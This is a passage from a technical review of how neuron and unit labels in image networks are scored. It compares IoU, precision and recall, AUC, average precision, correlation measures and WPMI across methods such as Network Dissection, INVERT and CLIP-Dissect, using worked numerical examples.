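| Overlap | 2,500 | 250 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Recall | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Highest possible IoU | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both units pass the threshold of 0.04, and both reach about half of their highest possible score. Half of the pixels where the building unit is active show a building, but only 5% of the pixels where the door-handle unit is active show a door handle. The door-handle unit may really be a door unit with a poor label, since an active area that covers doors would include many of their handles.

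However, the door-handle unit's precision is 100 times what an unrelated unit would have by chance, compared with only 10 times for the building unit. The door-handle unit therefore has the stronger statistical association with its concept, even though its label is a much worse description of where it is active.

By the same formula, a unit can score near the threshold while matching the concept poorly. If precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.04 means both are 0.077, so 92% of the active area lies off the concept. Even at an IoU of 0.1, both are only 0.18.

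The formula holds for each unit but not for averages over units. On the last layer of ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.14 and a mean recall of 0.15 for Network Dissection's labels. With these values, the formula would give an IoU of 0.08, but the mean IoU was 0.05.

### IoU and F1

Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, instead of IoU. In the same notation, F1 is 2I / (A + C). Oikarinen and colleagues prove that it follows directly from IoU:

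F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank a unit's candidate labels in the same order, and any threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other. An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077, and an IoU of 0.5 to an F1 of 0.67. At low values F1 is almost twice the IoU, so the same match looks better when reported as F1.

Mean IoU and mean F1 can still rank layers differently. Suppose one layer has two units with IoUs of 0.02 and 0.58, and another has two units with IoUs of 0.28 each. The first layer has the higher mean IoU, 0.30 against 0.28, but the second has the higher mean F1, 0.44 against 0.39. A researcher who compares layers by their mean score should therefore say whether that score is IoU or F1.

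### Coarse activation maps

A coarse activation map also lowers IoU. If its blocks are 16 pixels wide, the active region can easily extend 8 pixels too far on every side. This error alone reduces the IoU to 0.25 for a square object 16 pixels wide, but only to 0.83 for one 160 pixels wide.

*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates the same effect in image segmentation: boundary errors lower the IoU of small structures much more than that of large ones. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) notes both this bias and the effect of low-resolution maps when IoU is summed over many images. The paper builds on Net2Vec, which trains a weighted sum of a layer's channels to segment a concept, and confirms that Net2Vec's average IoU for object parts is below 0.05. If a combination of channels trained to find a part scores this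 low, a similar score for a single unit need not mean that the unit is a poor match. The low scores may reflect IoU's bias against small regions or a layer that represents parts badly, and IoU alone cannot distinguish between the two.

Small concepts thus score lower because the activation map is coarse, and large ones because the active area is small. IoU favors concepts about the same size as the active area, provided their separate pieces are large enough for the map to resolve.

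Enlarging the map by bilinear interpolation introduces a further distortion, because the area a map position covers then depends on how far its activation exceeds the cut-off. Suppose a single position is active and all its neighbours are at zero. If its activation is 10% above the cut-off, it covers about 2% of a block. At twice the cut-off it covers 61% of a block, and at ten times the cut-off, 2.7 blocks. *Net2Vec* applies the cut-off before enlarging the map, so the height of a peak does not affect its area.

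The alternative is to shrink the concept masks to the size of the map. Harth did this in *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas* (2022), a study of the 512 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, whose maps are only 7 by 7 cells. Harth divided each mask into 49 blocks of 256 pixels and counted a concept as present in a block if it covered at least 100 of its pixels. This avoids adding detail that the map does not contain, but it removes a lamp of 80 pixels from the annotations.

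Harth also points out that IoU ignores distance. An active cell right next to the concept lowers the score as much as one in a different image, although the adjacent cell may be no more than a rounding error.

### Scene labels that fill the image

Scene concepts such as "bedroom" cover the whole image, while most units are active on only a small part of it. Suppose a unit is active on a tenth of every bedroom image and nowhere else. Recall and IoU are both 0.1 if the researcher counts pixels, but both are 1 if the researcher counts whole images.

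La Rosa and colleagues found the same gap in real units. Most of the labels that Network Dissection gave to their ResNet-18 layer were scenes. On average, the units were active somewhere in 58% of the images that carried their label, but on only 15% of the labelled area.

Scene labels are nevertheless common. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) finds directions in a network's activations and checks them with Network Dissection, still using the threshold of 0.04. In ResNet-18, its directions matched 269 different concepts, 165 of which were scenes.

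A scene label partly makes up for its low recall because every active pixel in an image of that scene counts as a hit. Take a unit that responds to pillows and is active on 5,000 out of a million pixels. Bedrooms cover 20,000 pixels and contain 3,000 of the active ones. Pillows cover 1,000 pixels, all of them in bedrooms, and contain only 500 of the active ones, because the unit's coarse activation map spills over onto the bed and the wall. The IoU is 0.14 with "bedroom" and 0.09 with "pillow", so the unit's label is "bedroom".

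Harth proposed a score called ImRoU, "intersection minus random intersection over union", to make such labels less likely. For each image, it subtracts part of the overlap that would be expected if the concept's pixels were scattered at random over that image:

ImRoU = (sum over images of (|active ∩ concept| − r · |active| · |concept| / n)) / (sum over images of |active ∪ concept|)

Here n is the number of pixels or cells in the image, and r sets the strength of the penalty. In Harth's example, a unit is active on 14 of 49 cells, the label covers 21, and the two overlap on 7. Random placement would give an overlap of 14 × 21 / 49 = 6. With r = 0.75, the image contributes 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 to the numerator instead of 7. Harth then divides the total by the highest score possible for that unit, which does not change how its labels rank.

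A scene label fills the image, so its random overlap is the same as its actual overlap. With r = 1 every scene label would score zero, which Harth considered too harsh. With r = 0.75, a scene label keeps a quarter of its IoU before the final division. If the pillow unit's activity and the pillows are spread evenly over the bedroom images, its random overlap with pillows is only 150 pixels:

| Label | Overlap | Random overlap | IoU | ImRoU (r = 0.75, before the final division) |
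|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Pillow | 500 | 150 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Maximising ImRoU instead of IoU can change a unit's label from "bedroom" to "pillow". Harth found a large shift of this kind, from scenes to other concepts, in ResNet-18, using formulas of three concepts. When the search maximised IoU, 58% of the concepts in the formulas were scenes, and only 52 of the 512 units had a formula without a scene. When it maximised ImRoU, the share of scenes fell to 14%, and 331 units had a formula without a scene.

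This shows the penalty works as intended, but not that the new labels are more accurate. Harth's main evidence against the scene labels is that units with three scenes in their formula were active on almost the same small parts of images as units with none. But a unit could respond to bedrooms as a whole and still be active on only a few cells, because each cell in a deep layer draws on a large part of the image. ImRoU would penalise the right label for such a unit, since it gives much more weight to where in an image the unit is active than to which images activate it.

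## Precision and recall for a unit

The building unit and the door-handle unit in the previous section had the same IoU, although one missed most of its concept and the other was active mostly outside its own. Precision and recall measure these two mistakes separately.

Precision measures how reliably an active unit indicates that the concept is present. It is the right score for using a lamp unit to find photographs of lamps. Recall measures how often the unit responds when the concept is present. It matters for concluding from an inactive unit that an image has no lamp, or for switching the unit off to stop a network from responding to lamps. If the unit's activation is already zero on most lamps, switching it off won't change the network's response to them.

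Either score alone can suggest the wrong label. For example, the "pets" unit from the first section had perfect precision for "animal" and perfect recall for "dog". Both scores also depend on the cut-off. A very strict one usually gives high precision, and one so loose that the unit is active everywhere gives a recall of 1 for every concept. A high value of one score therefore means little without the other score at the same cut-off.

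### Selectivity measures in AlexNet

Neuroscientists call a cell selective if it responds much more strongly to one category than to others. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied a range of neuroscientists' selectivity measures to the same units of AlexNet. Their version of the network sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They recorded the responses of 233 units in its last convolutional layer (conv5) and 4,977 in the next two layers (fc6 and fc7) to the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly.

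| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | share of the unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (mean activation on the class − mean on all other images) / (sum of the two means) |
| Hit rate | recall: share of the class's images above the cut-off |
| False-alarm rate | share of all other images above the cut-off |
| Maximum informedness | highest value of hit rate minus false-alarm rate, over all classes and cut-offs |
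| Recall at perfect precision | share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image of another class |

By CCMAS, AlexNet is full of selective units: 1,487 of the 2,239 units in fc7 scored above 0.9. Only 14 of them had a precision above 0.9. The two measures often disagree about individual units, as these examples show (precision here is for the top 100 images):

| Unit | CCMAS | Precision |
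|---|---|---|
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

CCMAS can be high for an unselective unit because many units have zero activation on most images. The mean over images outside the class is then close to zero, and any class with a moderate mean gets a score near 1. If the means are 3 and 0.1, CCMAS is 0.94, even if hundreds of images from other classes activate the unit more than any image in the class does. One unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but its highest precision for any class was 0.14, for "orangutan". CCMAS can also be too low. A unit with an activation of 0.9 on every image of one class and 0.8 on every other image separates the class perfectly but has a CCMAS of 0.06.

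Precision can also mislead. Unit fc6.1199 looks like a Monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of its 60 most activating images show one. But the photographs include 1,241 Monarchs, so its recall at that cut-off is only 0.05. Any cut-off that only 60 images exceed must miss at least 95% of the Monarchs, so the low recall is weak evidence against the unit being a Monarch detector. Stronger evidence is that Monarchs appear across the unit's entire range of activation, and that 72 of them do not activate it at all.

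Recall at perfect precision does not depend on a fixed number of images. The highest value in the network was 0.08, for fc7.255, another Monarch unit. At least one non-Monarch image activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did. A single odd photograph can greatly lower this score, so Gale and colleagues also measured recall at 95% precision, with similar results.

A unit can have high maximum informedness and still have low precision. The best unit by this measure, again for Monarchs, scored 0.91, so it was active on at least 91% of the Monarchs and at most 9% of the other images. But there are about 720,000 other images. If the unit is active on 5% of them, it produces 36,000 false alarms, about 30 for every Monarch it finds.

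Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" above 99% for this unit and of at least 96% for every unit. These figures are not the false-alarm rate in the table, which cannot exceed 9% for the best unit. They give the share of active images that do not belong to the class, or one minus precision. (For the best unit, the class sizes imply a share of at most 98%.)

The figures also depend on the choice of cut-off. Informedness gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight however rare the class is, so for one class in a thousand it favours a loose cut-off with very low precision. A stricter cut-off would have given these units better precision but worse recall. No cut-off the researchers tried gave the units both high precision and high recall, which is the evidence against calling them butterfly detectors.

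### Units that Network Dissection had called bus detectors

Gale and colleagues then turned to VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They did not run Network Dissection themselves, but took 49 units that had already passed its threshold of 0.04 for "bus". They tested these on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which belonged to one of three bus classes. Precision is the share of buses among each unit's top 100 images, so recall at the same cut-off is a third of it:

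| Network and training data | Unit with the highest IoU | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 320 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 824 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 494 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 49 units had a precision above 0.58, so none met the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. The top 100 images for unit 494 included no buses. A looser cut-off does not help. Unit 320 of VGG-16 had some activation on 99% of the bus images but also on 49% of the others, so a cut-off of zero gives a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.006.

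This test is harsher than the one the units had passed. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm for a bus unit even if it contains a bus. The AlexNet comparison is also limited, to the network's 1,000 output classes. A unit that responds to wheels or to dogs' faces would look unselective because it responds to images from many classes. The results are therefore stronger evidence against detectors of whole ImageNet classes than against units that match some other concept.

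Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some cut-off, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Recall and precision must then both exceed 0.5, which requires an IoU above 0.33. Applied to pixels, this standard would exclude every unit displayed on the *Network Dissection* project page, where the highest IoU is 0.293.

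Selectivity measures still disagree in more recent work. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, looked for face-selective units in a VGG-16 trained on both faces and objects. A ratio index, based on how much more strongly a unit responds to faces than to other things, selected up to 20% of the units in a layer, while three statistical measures selected at most 3%. When they scored whole channels instead of single positions, d-prime, one of the three statistical measures, selected the most, at up to 35%. They also ranked the channels by how much switching each one off mattered. The ratio index matched this ranking best, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.29.

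### Signalling a concept without covering it

Defenders of object detectors can reply that a unit may signal a concept reliably without responding to every instance of it. If a unit is active only on Monarchs, its activity is good evidence of a Monarch, even if it misses most of them. Other units can respond to the rest.

Klotz and colleagues argue that high recall is not crucial for a single sparse-autoencoder feature, because several features can represent one concept together. For example, if one feature responds only to school buses, another only to trolleybuses and a third only to minibuses, each has low recall for "bus", but together they find buses of all three types. Their matching method therefore starts with the feature that best fits the concept, sets aside the images it accounts for, and looks for another feature that fits the rest. It combines the features with OR and stops when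 F1 no longer improves.

To choose each feature, they recommend F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

A feature with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.2 scores 0.50, while one with the values reversed scores 0.24. F1 would be 0.32 for both. In tests on photographs of birds and everyday scenes, groups of up to three features consistently matched annotated concepts better than single features did. Choosing from many features can be expected to improve the match somewhat by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder.

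Recall can also be low over pixels but high over images. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each token (image patch) in a transformer activates a direction that stands for a concept. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept were more active than 98% of the tokens from images without it. Yet most images with the concept had at least one token above that level.

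That last result is weak evidence, since images without the concept also have, on average, two such tokens in every hundred. The detection results are stronger evidence. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using only the most active tokens to decide whether an image contained a concept gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. Including activations below the top 5–10% of those on the concept made detection worse. A direction can therefore be a good sign that an image contains a dog even if it is inactive on most of the dog.

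This reply works only for units with high precision. It could justify matching the two Monarch units to their concept at a strict cut-off, but not the bus units, whose top-activating images often show something else.

Misses can also follow a pattern that makes the label wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a known problem in language models called feature absorption, in which a "math" feature fails to activate on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. The label "math" is then too broad, which shows up as low recall. Other misses depend on which other features are active. Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features active at a time, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a feature can drop out because others outrank it, even though the evidence for it is still there.

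### Why longer formulas have higher IoU

When a label misses part of a unit's activity, a researcher can make the label longer. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this with formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT. They labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using the top 0.5% of activations. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

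The best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.049. The ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields, raises the IoU to 0.169. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, for which the annotations have no single word. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. For example, one unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responded to vertical rails. They also found that the network classified images more accurately when units with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31), and that this correlation grew with the length of the formulas.

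These are good reasons to think that some of the gain is real. But IoU would rise with formula length anyway, because the search adds a concept only if doing so raises IoU, and when IoU is low this is easy. Suppose that the search adds a concept with OR, and that the new concept does not overlap the old label. IoU then rises if

(new concept's active pixels) / (new concept's inactive pixels) > current IoU

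When a formula's IoU is 0.05, adding a concept can improve it even if the unit is inactive on 95% of the concept's area. With a cut-off at the top 0.5% of activations, being active on 5% of that area is ten times the rate expected by chance. The added concept therefore need not be noise, but it may still describe the unit poorly.

For example, suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels, and 300 of them fall on lamps, which cover 1,300 pixels. The IoU with "lamp" is 0.05. Fireplaces cover another 2,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 200 of these. Changing the label to "lamp OR fireplace" raises the IoU to 0.064 and precision from 0.06 to 0.10, but lowers recall from 0.23 to 0.15. Adding a concept with OR can never lower precision, because the label keeps every pixel it already covered.

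Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on four networks. The formula had the higher IoU for 99.8% of the units in ResNet-18 and for all 256 in AlexNet. They object to using the same score both to choose the formula and to judge it, because a longer formula then nearly always scores higher.

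### Detection Accuracy

As an independent check, Makinwa and colleagues proposed a score called Detection Accuracy:

Detection Accuracy = (images in which the unit is active on some part of the label) / (images that contain the label)

This score is recall, counted over images. It includes only images that contain the label, so the unit's activity in other images doesn't affect it. An image counts as a hit if the overlap is at least one pixel.

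In ResNet-18, the three-concept formula scored higher on Detection Accuracy than the single concept for 43% of units and lower for 56%. In AlexNet, the formula scored higher for 61% of units. The average score fell as formulas grew to ten concepts, which Makinwa and colleagues take as a sign that Detection Accuracy penalises long explanations.

If two concepts never appear in the same image, the Detection Accuracy of "A OR B" is the average of their separate values, weighted by the number of images, so it cannot exceed the higher one. For example, a unit for sports fields might be active on the field in 90% of bullring images and 70% of tennis-court images. "Bullring" then has a higher Detection Accuracy than "bullring OR tennis court", although the longer label describes the unit better.

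This weakness became clear when Makinwa and colleagues used Detection Accuracy to choose the labels. At each step, the search still kept the formulas with the highest IoU, but then chose the one with the highest Detection Accuracy. About 85.5% of the units got a single concept, because the search settled early on whichever concept the unit detected most often. To judge the labels, the researchers correlated a unit's score with the network's accuracy on images that activated the unit or contained its label. For Detection Accuracy, the correlation fell from 0.33 with ordinary three-concept formulas to 0.22 with these labels.

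They then used the score only to decide when to stop adding concepts. The correlation recovered to 0.34, and 245 of the 512 units kept a single concept. On inspection, the single concept captured the general idea of the longer formula for 179 of these units. For the other 66, the longer formulas had not improved the score. Makinwa and colleagues conclude that Detection Accuracy is better for evaluating labels than for finding them. Their correlations support this only indirectly, since a network can classify images well whether or not a unit's label is right.

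In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues kept the name "Detection Accuracy" but counted pixels instead of images. They called the old image count "Samples Coverage" and added two forms of precision. For the last layer of ResNet-18, the averages were:

| Score | Name in the 2023 paper | Single concept | Three-concept formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision over pixels | Activation Coverage | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Precision over images | Explanation Coverage | 0.14 | 0.14 |
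| Recall over pixels | Detection Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Recall over images | Samples Coverage | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| IoU | IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Detection Accuracy is higher for the single concepts under the 2021 definition and higher for the formulas under the 2023 definition. Anyone comparing Detection Accuracy across papers therefore has to check which definition each paper uses.

### Reporting both scores

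La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting several scores together, because each has a weakness when used alone. Precision and recall are the most useful pair. A reader can calculate a unit's IoU, F1 or F0.5 from them, but cannot work out precision and recall from any one of those scores. The pair is meaningful only if both values use the same cut-off and both count pixels or both count images. Reporting the active fraction and the concept frequency also helps, since an unrelated unit would have recall equal to the active fraction and precision equal to the concept frequency.

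In their 2025 work on open-vocabulary explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin still search for the formula with the highest IoU, but they also report its precision and recall. In the highest activation range of a ResNet-18, mean IoU was similar for labels based on human annotations (0.070) and labels based on masks from a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary (0.065). Precision was higher with the model's masks (0.21 versus 0.18), and recall was lower (0.11 versus 0.14). This means the model's labels covered a larger share of the units' activity, but the units were active on a smaller share of what those labels covered.

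## AUC, correlation and other scores that use the full range of activation

IoU, precision and recall treat an activation barely above the cut-off the same as the strongest one in the dataset. Several other scores distinguish between the two, but they can differ widely for the same unit. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 images show a lamp, and that these 10 rank 91st to 100th by a unit's activation, behind 90 images without lamps. As a match for "lamp", this unit scores 0.991 by AUC, about 0.06 by average precision and 0.10 by IoU at the top 1%.

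Most of these scores use one activation per image, which for a channel is usually the average of its activation map. Researchers then need image labels instead of masks, but they can't tell from the average where in the image the unit is active.

### AUC

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it:

AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation) / (all pairs of one image with the concept and one without)

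The AUC is 1 for a unit that perfectly separates images with the concept from images without it, and about 0.5 for a unit unrelated to the concept. In the example, each lamp image activates the unit more strongly than 9,900 of the 9,990 images without lamps do, so the AUC is 0.991.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, built a labelling method called INVERT on this score. It labels each unit with the concept, or logical combination of concepts, that has the highest AUC. They ran it mostly on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the 1,000 class labels and 473 broader categories such as "motor vehicle".

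The INVERT paper also compares INVERT with Network Dissection on the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, where each unit's correct label is its class name. INVERT found the correct label for 73% to 87% of the units, and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. However, these outputs are single numbers, so Network Dissection had no activation maps to compare with its masks, and the masks were only boxes around the objects. On the outputs of two segmentation models, which do have maps, INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% on one model, and they tied on the other. AUC therefore probably doesn't explain most of the large gap on the classifiers.

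AUC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney U statistic, so it can be used to test whether activations differ significantly between images with and without the concept. For one unit of a vision transformer, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

A statistically significant AUC can still mean a weak match. With 50 images of a class among 50,000, an AUC of 0.58 is significant at the 0.05 level. Like chance IoU, the p-value applies to one concept chosen in advance, but INVERT picks the best of many. If a unit were unrelated to all 1,473 concepts, about 74 of them would pass at 0.05 by chance. The standard correction, dividing 0.05 by the number of concepts, would raise the required AUC to about 0.67. The lamp unit would still pass, although 90 of its top 100 images have no lamp.

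AUC has the same blind spot as maximum informedness: when the concept is rare, even a lot of false alarms hardly lower the score. This favours narrow labels. If a label leaves out some of the trucks that activate a unit, those trucks simply join the nearly 50,000 images without the concept. Bykov and colleagues counter this by setting a minimum share of images that a label must cover. As they raised it, the label of one ResNet-18 unit became broader and its AUC fell:

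| Label | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The label with the highest AUC can also change when the list of concepts grows. INVERT first labelled another ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon". After the researchers added 50 photographs with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Even with an AUC this high, about 500 other images could activate the unit more than a typical image with a Chinese watermark does. The new label is still quite believable, because the unit has one of the three largest weights to the class "carton" and earlier work had found that ImageNet classifiers rely on such watermarks.

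The treatment of ties also affects AUC, because many sparse-autoencoder features are exactly zero on most images. Bykov and colleagues' formula counts a tied pair as zero, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues count it as half, so only the second rule gives an unrelated feature an AUC of 0.5. A feature that is active on 60% of lamp images and on nothing else has an AUC of 0.6 by the first rule and 0.8 by the second.

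### Average precision

To calculate average precision, the researcher sets the cut-off at the activation of each image with the concept in turn, measures precision there, and averages the results:

average precision = (sum over images with the concept of precision at that image's rank) / (number of images with the concept)

For the lamp unit, precision is 1/91 at the first lamp, 2/92 at the second and 10/100 at the last. The average over all 10 lamps is 0.057. The 90 false alarms reduce this score drastically because it compares them with the 10 lamps rather than with the 9,990 other images.

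The weakness of average precision is that its chance level depends on the concept. An unrelated unit scores about p, the concept's frequency. A score of 0.057 is therefore 57 times chance for the lamps but would be far below chance for a concept found in half of the images.

Oikarinen and colleagues found no earlier evaluation of unit labels that used average precision. They added it to NeuronEval because statisticians recommend it for rare categories.

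### The two directions of AUC and average precision

Both scores rank the images by one quantity and treat the other as yes-or-no. The versions above rank the images by activation to predict whether the concept is present. NeuronEval calls these versions "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC" (area under the precision–recall curve, another name for average precision).

A researcher can also rank the images by how likely they are to contain the concept, according to human raters or a model, and measure how well this ranking predicts whether the unit is active. NeuronEval calls these versions simply "AUC" and "AUPRC". They can use graded concept labels but need an activation cut-off, since the unit must count as either active or inactive on each image.

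The direction makes a large difference to the AUC. With a cut-off at the top 1%, 10 of the lamp unit's 100 active images show a lamp, so they rank above every inactive image. The other 90 tie with the inactive images, because none of those shows a lamp either. The AUC in this direction is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 / 2 = 0.55, compared with 0.991 in the other. Average precision differs less, at 0.11 in this direction and 0.06 in the other.

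INVERT uses the first direction. For the second, Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, who showed people a group of strongly activating images instead of a verbal label and asked whether new images were similar.

### Pearson correlation and linear explanations

Pearson correlation measures how closely activation and concept rise and fall together across all images:

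correlation = average over images of (activation − mean activation) × (concept − mean concept) / (standard deviation of activation × standard deviation of concept)

It ranges from −1 to 1 and needs no cut-off on either side. An unrelated unit scores about 0.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that a label should account for a unit's whole range of activation. To support this, they set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting from the images that activated the channel most:

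| Most activating images | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 0.2% has nearly eight times the effect of an average one, but most of the total effect comes from images outside that group. However, the total includes very small changes on thousands of images, and some of these changes may not matter to anyone using the network.

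They describe each channel with a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single label. One channel's explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The channel also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals, which a label based only on its top images would miss.

To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng get the probability that each concept appears in each image from annotations or from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image. They then use these probabilities to predict the channel's activation with a regression that favours few concepts, and a further search keeps at most ten. For the evaluation, a different SigLIP model predicts activations on new images from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. If the first model's estimates for a concept were wrong, reusing that model in the evaluation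 would repeat the error and inflate the score.

Correlation can also be computed across parts of an image. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o writes an explanation of a neuron, and a segmentation model marks where the described thing appears in an image. The score is the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activation across the image's tokens.

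Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on each of 100 lamp images and 0 on 9,900 others. Its correlation with "lamp" is 1. If its activation on a single lamp image is 50 instead, the correlation falls to 0.29, although the unit still separates the two groups perfectly and its AUC is still 1.

### Mean activation difference and Spearman correlation

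The mean activation difference, or MAD, is the simplest of these scores:

MAD = (mean activation on images with the concept) − (mean activation on images without it)

The CCMAS measure from the previous section divides this difference by the sum of the two means. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for labelling methods, reports MAD and AUC for images generated from each label.

MAD is on the scale of the unit's own activations, so researchers cannot compare units by it without first adjusting for scale. A more serious problem is that it takes no account of how many images carry the concept. A label that covers only the three lamp images with the strongest activations has a higher MAD than one that covers all the lamps. For yes-or-no labels, the definitions give a direct link to Pearson correlation, which does include the concept frequency p:

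correlation = √(p(1 − p)) × MAD / (standard deviation of activation)

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so a single extreme activation cannot distort it. In NeuronEval's survey, the studies that use it are about sparse-autoencoder features in language models. It has a severe problem with rare concepts, as its relation to AUC shows. If the concept is yes-or-no and no activations are tied, then for a large dataset

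Spearman correlation = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5)

For a concept found in one image out of 1,000, even a perfect unit scores only 0.055, and the lamp unit scores 0.054. The scores are this low because nearly all the differences in rank are among the 9,990 images without a lamp, where the order has nothing to do with lamps.

### Cosine similarity and a unit's average activation

Cosine similarity resembles Pearson correlation but does not subtract the means:

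cosine = (sum of activation × concept) / (√(sum of activation²) × √(sum of concept²))

This makes it depend on the unit's average activation. Take again the unit with an activation of 1 on 100 lamp images and 0 on 9,900 others, and suppose that 5,000 images, including all the lamps, show indoor scenes. Adding 1 to every activation changes the label:

| Label | Cosine before | Cosine after | Correlation, before and after |
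|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Indoor scene | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

After the constant is added, the unit has a positive activation on every image, so the cosine is highest for concepts that are present in many images. The next layer could cancel the constant by adjusting its bias, so the addition changes nothing important about the unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the effect of adding 1 to every activation in a concept-bottleneck model, a network with units trained to detect named concepts, in this case bird features such as wing colour. They measured how consistently each score ranked a unit's correct concept above incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result for cosine fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table, although their text gives 0.99 to 0.01. The results for all the other scores stayed the same. They recommend Pearson correlation instead of cosine. The two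 should nearly agree for a unit that is inactive on most images, because its mean activation is close to zero.

### Weighted pointwise mutual information in CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label units without any annotated images. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to estimate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. Their score is based on weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI:

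WPMI = (sum over the unit's top images of log P(concept | image)) − λ × log P(concept)

The first term is high if CLIP matches the concept to all of the top images. The second lowers the score of concepts that would fit almost any set of images, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. CLIP-Dissect estimates P(concept) from the top images of all the units in the layer, so a unit's label can depend on which other units the researcher includes.

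NeuronEval uses a simpler version. For each top image, it takes the log of the concept's probability and subtracts λ times the log of the concept's average probability over the whole dataset. Suppose CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 on every top image, and their averages are 0.2 and 0.02. With λ = 0, "animal" scores higher. With λ = 1, each image contributes log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.9 for "animal" and log(0.4 / 0.02) = 3.0 for "dog", so "dog" scores higher.

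A single top image can make a concept's WPMI very low if CLIP gives the concept a probability near zero on that image, because the logarithm has no lower limit. Oikarinen and Weng therefore prefer a variant, SoftWPMI, in which each image belongs to the top set with some probability. This probability falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for the rest. An image without the concept then lowers the first term by at most 6.2 if it ranks first and 3.5 if it ranks 100th.

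CLIP-Dissect starts from the activations on the whole dataset, but both versions still apply a cut-off. WPMI uses only the top 28 images and SoftWPMI only the top 100. When Oikarinen and Weng looked at random images from the top 1% and 5% for some of the most interpretable units, many showed things only slightly related to the label.

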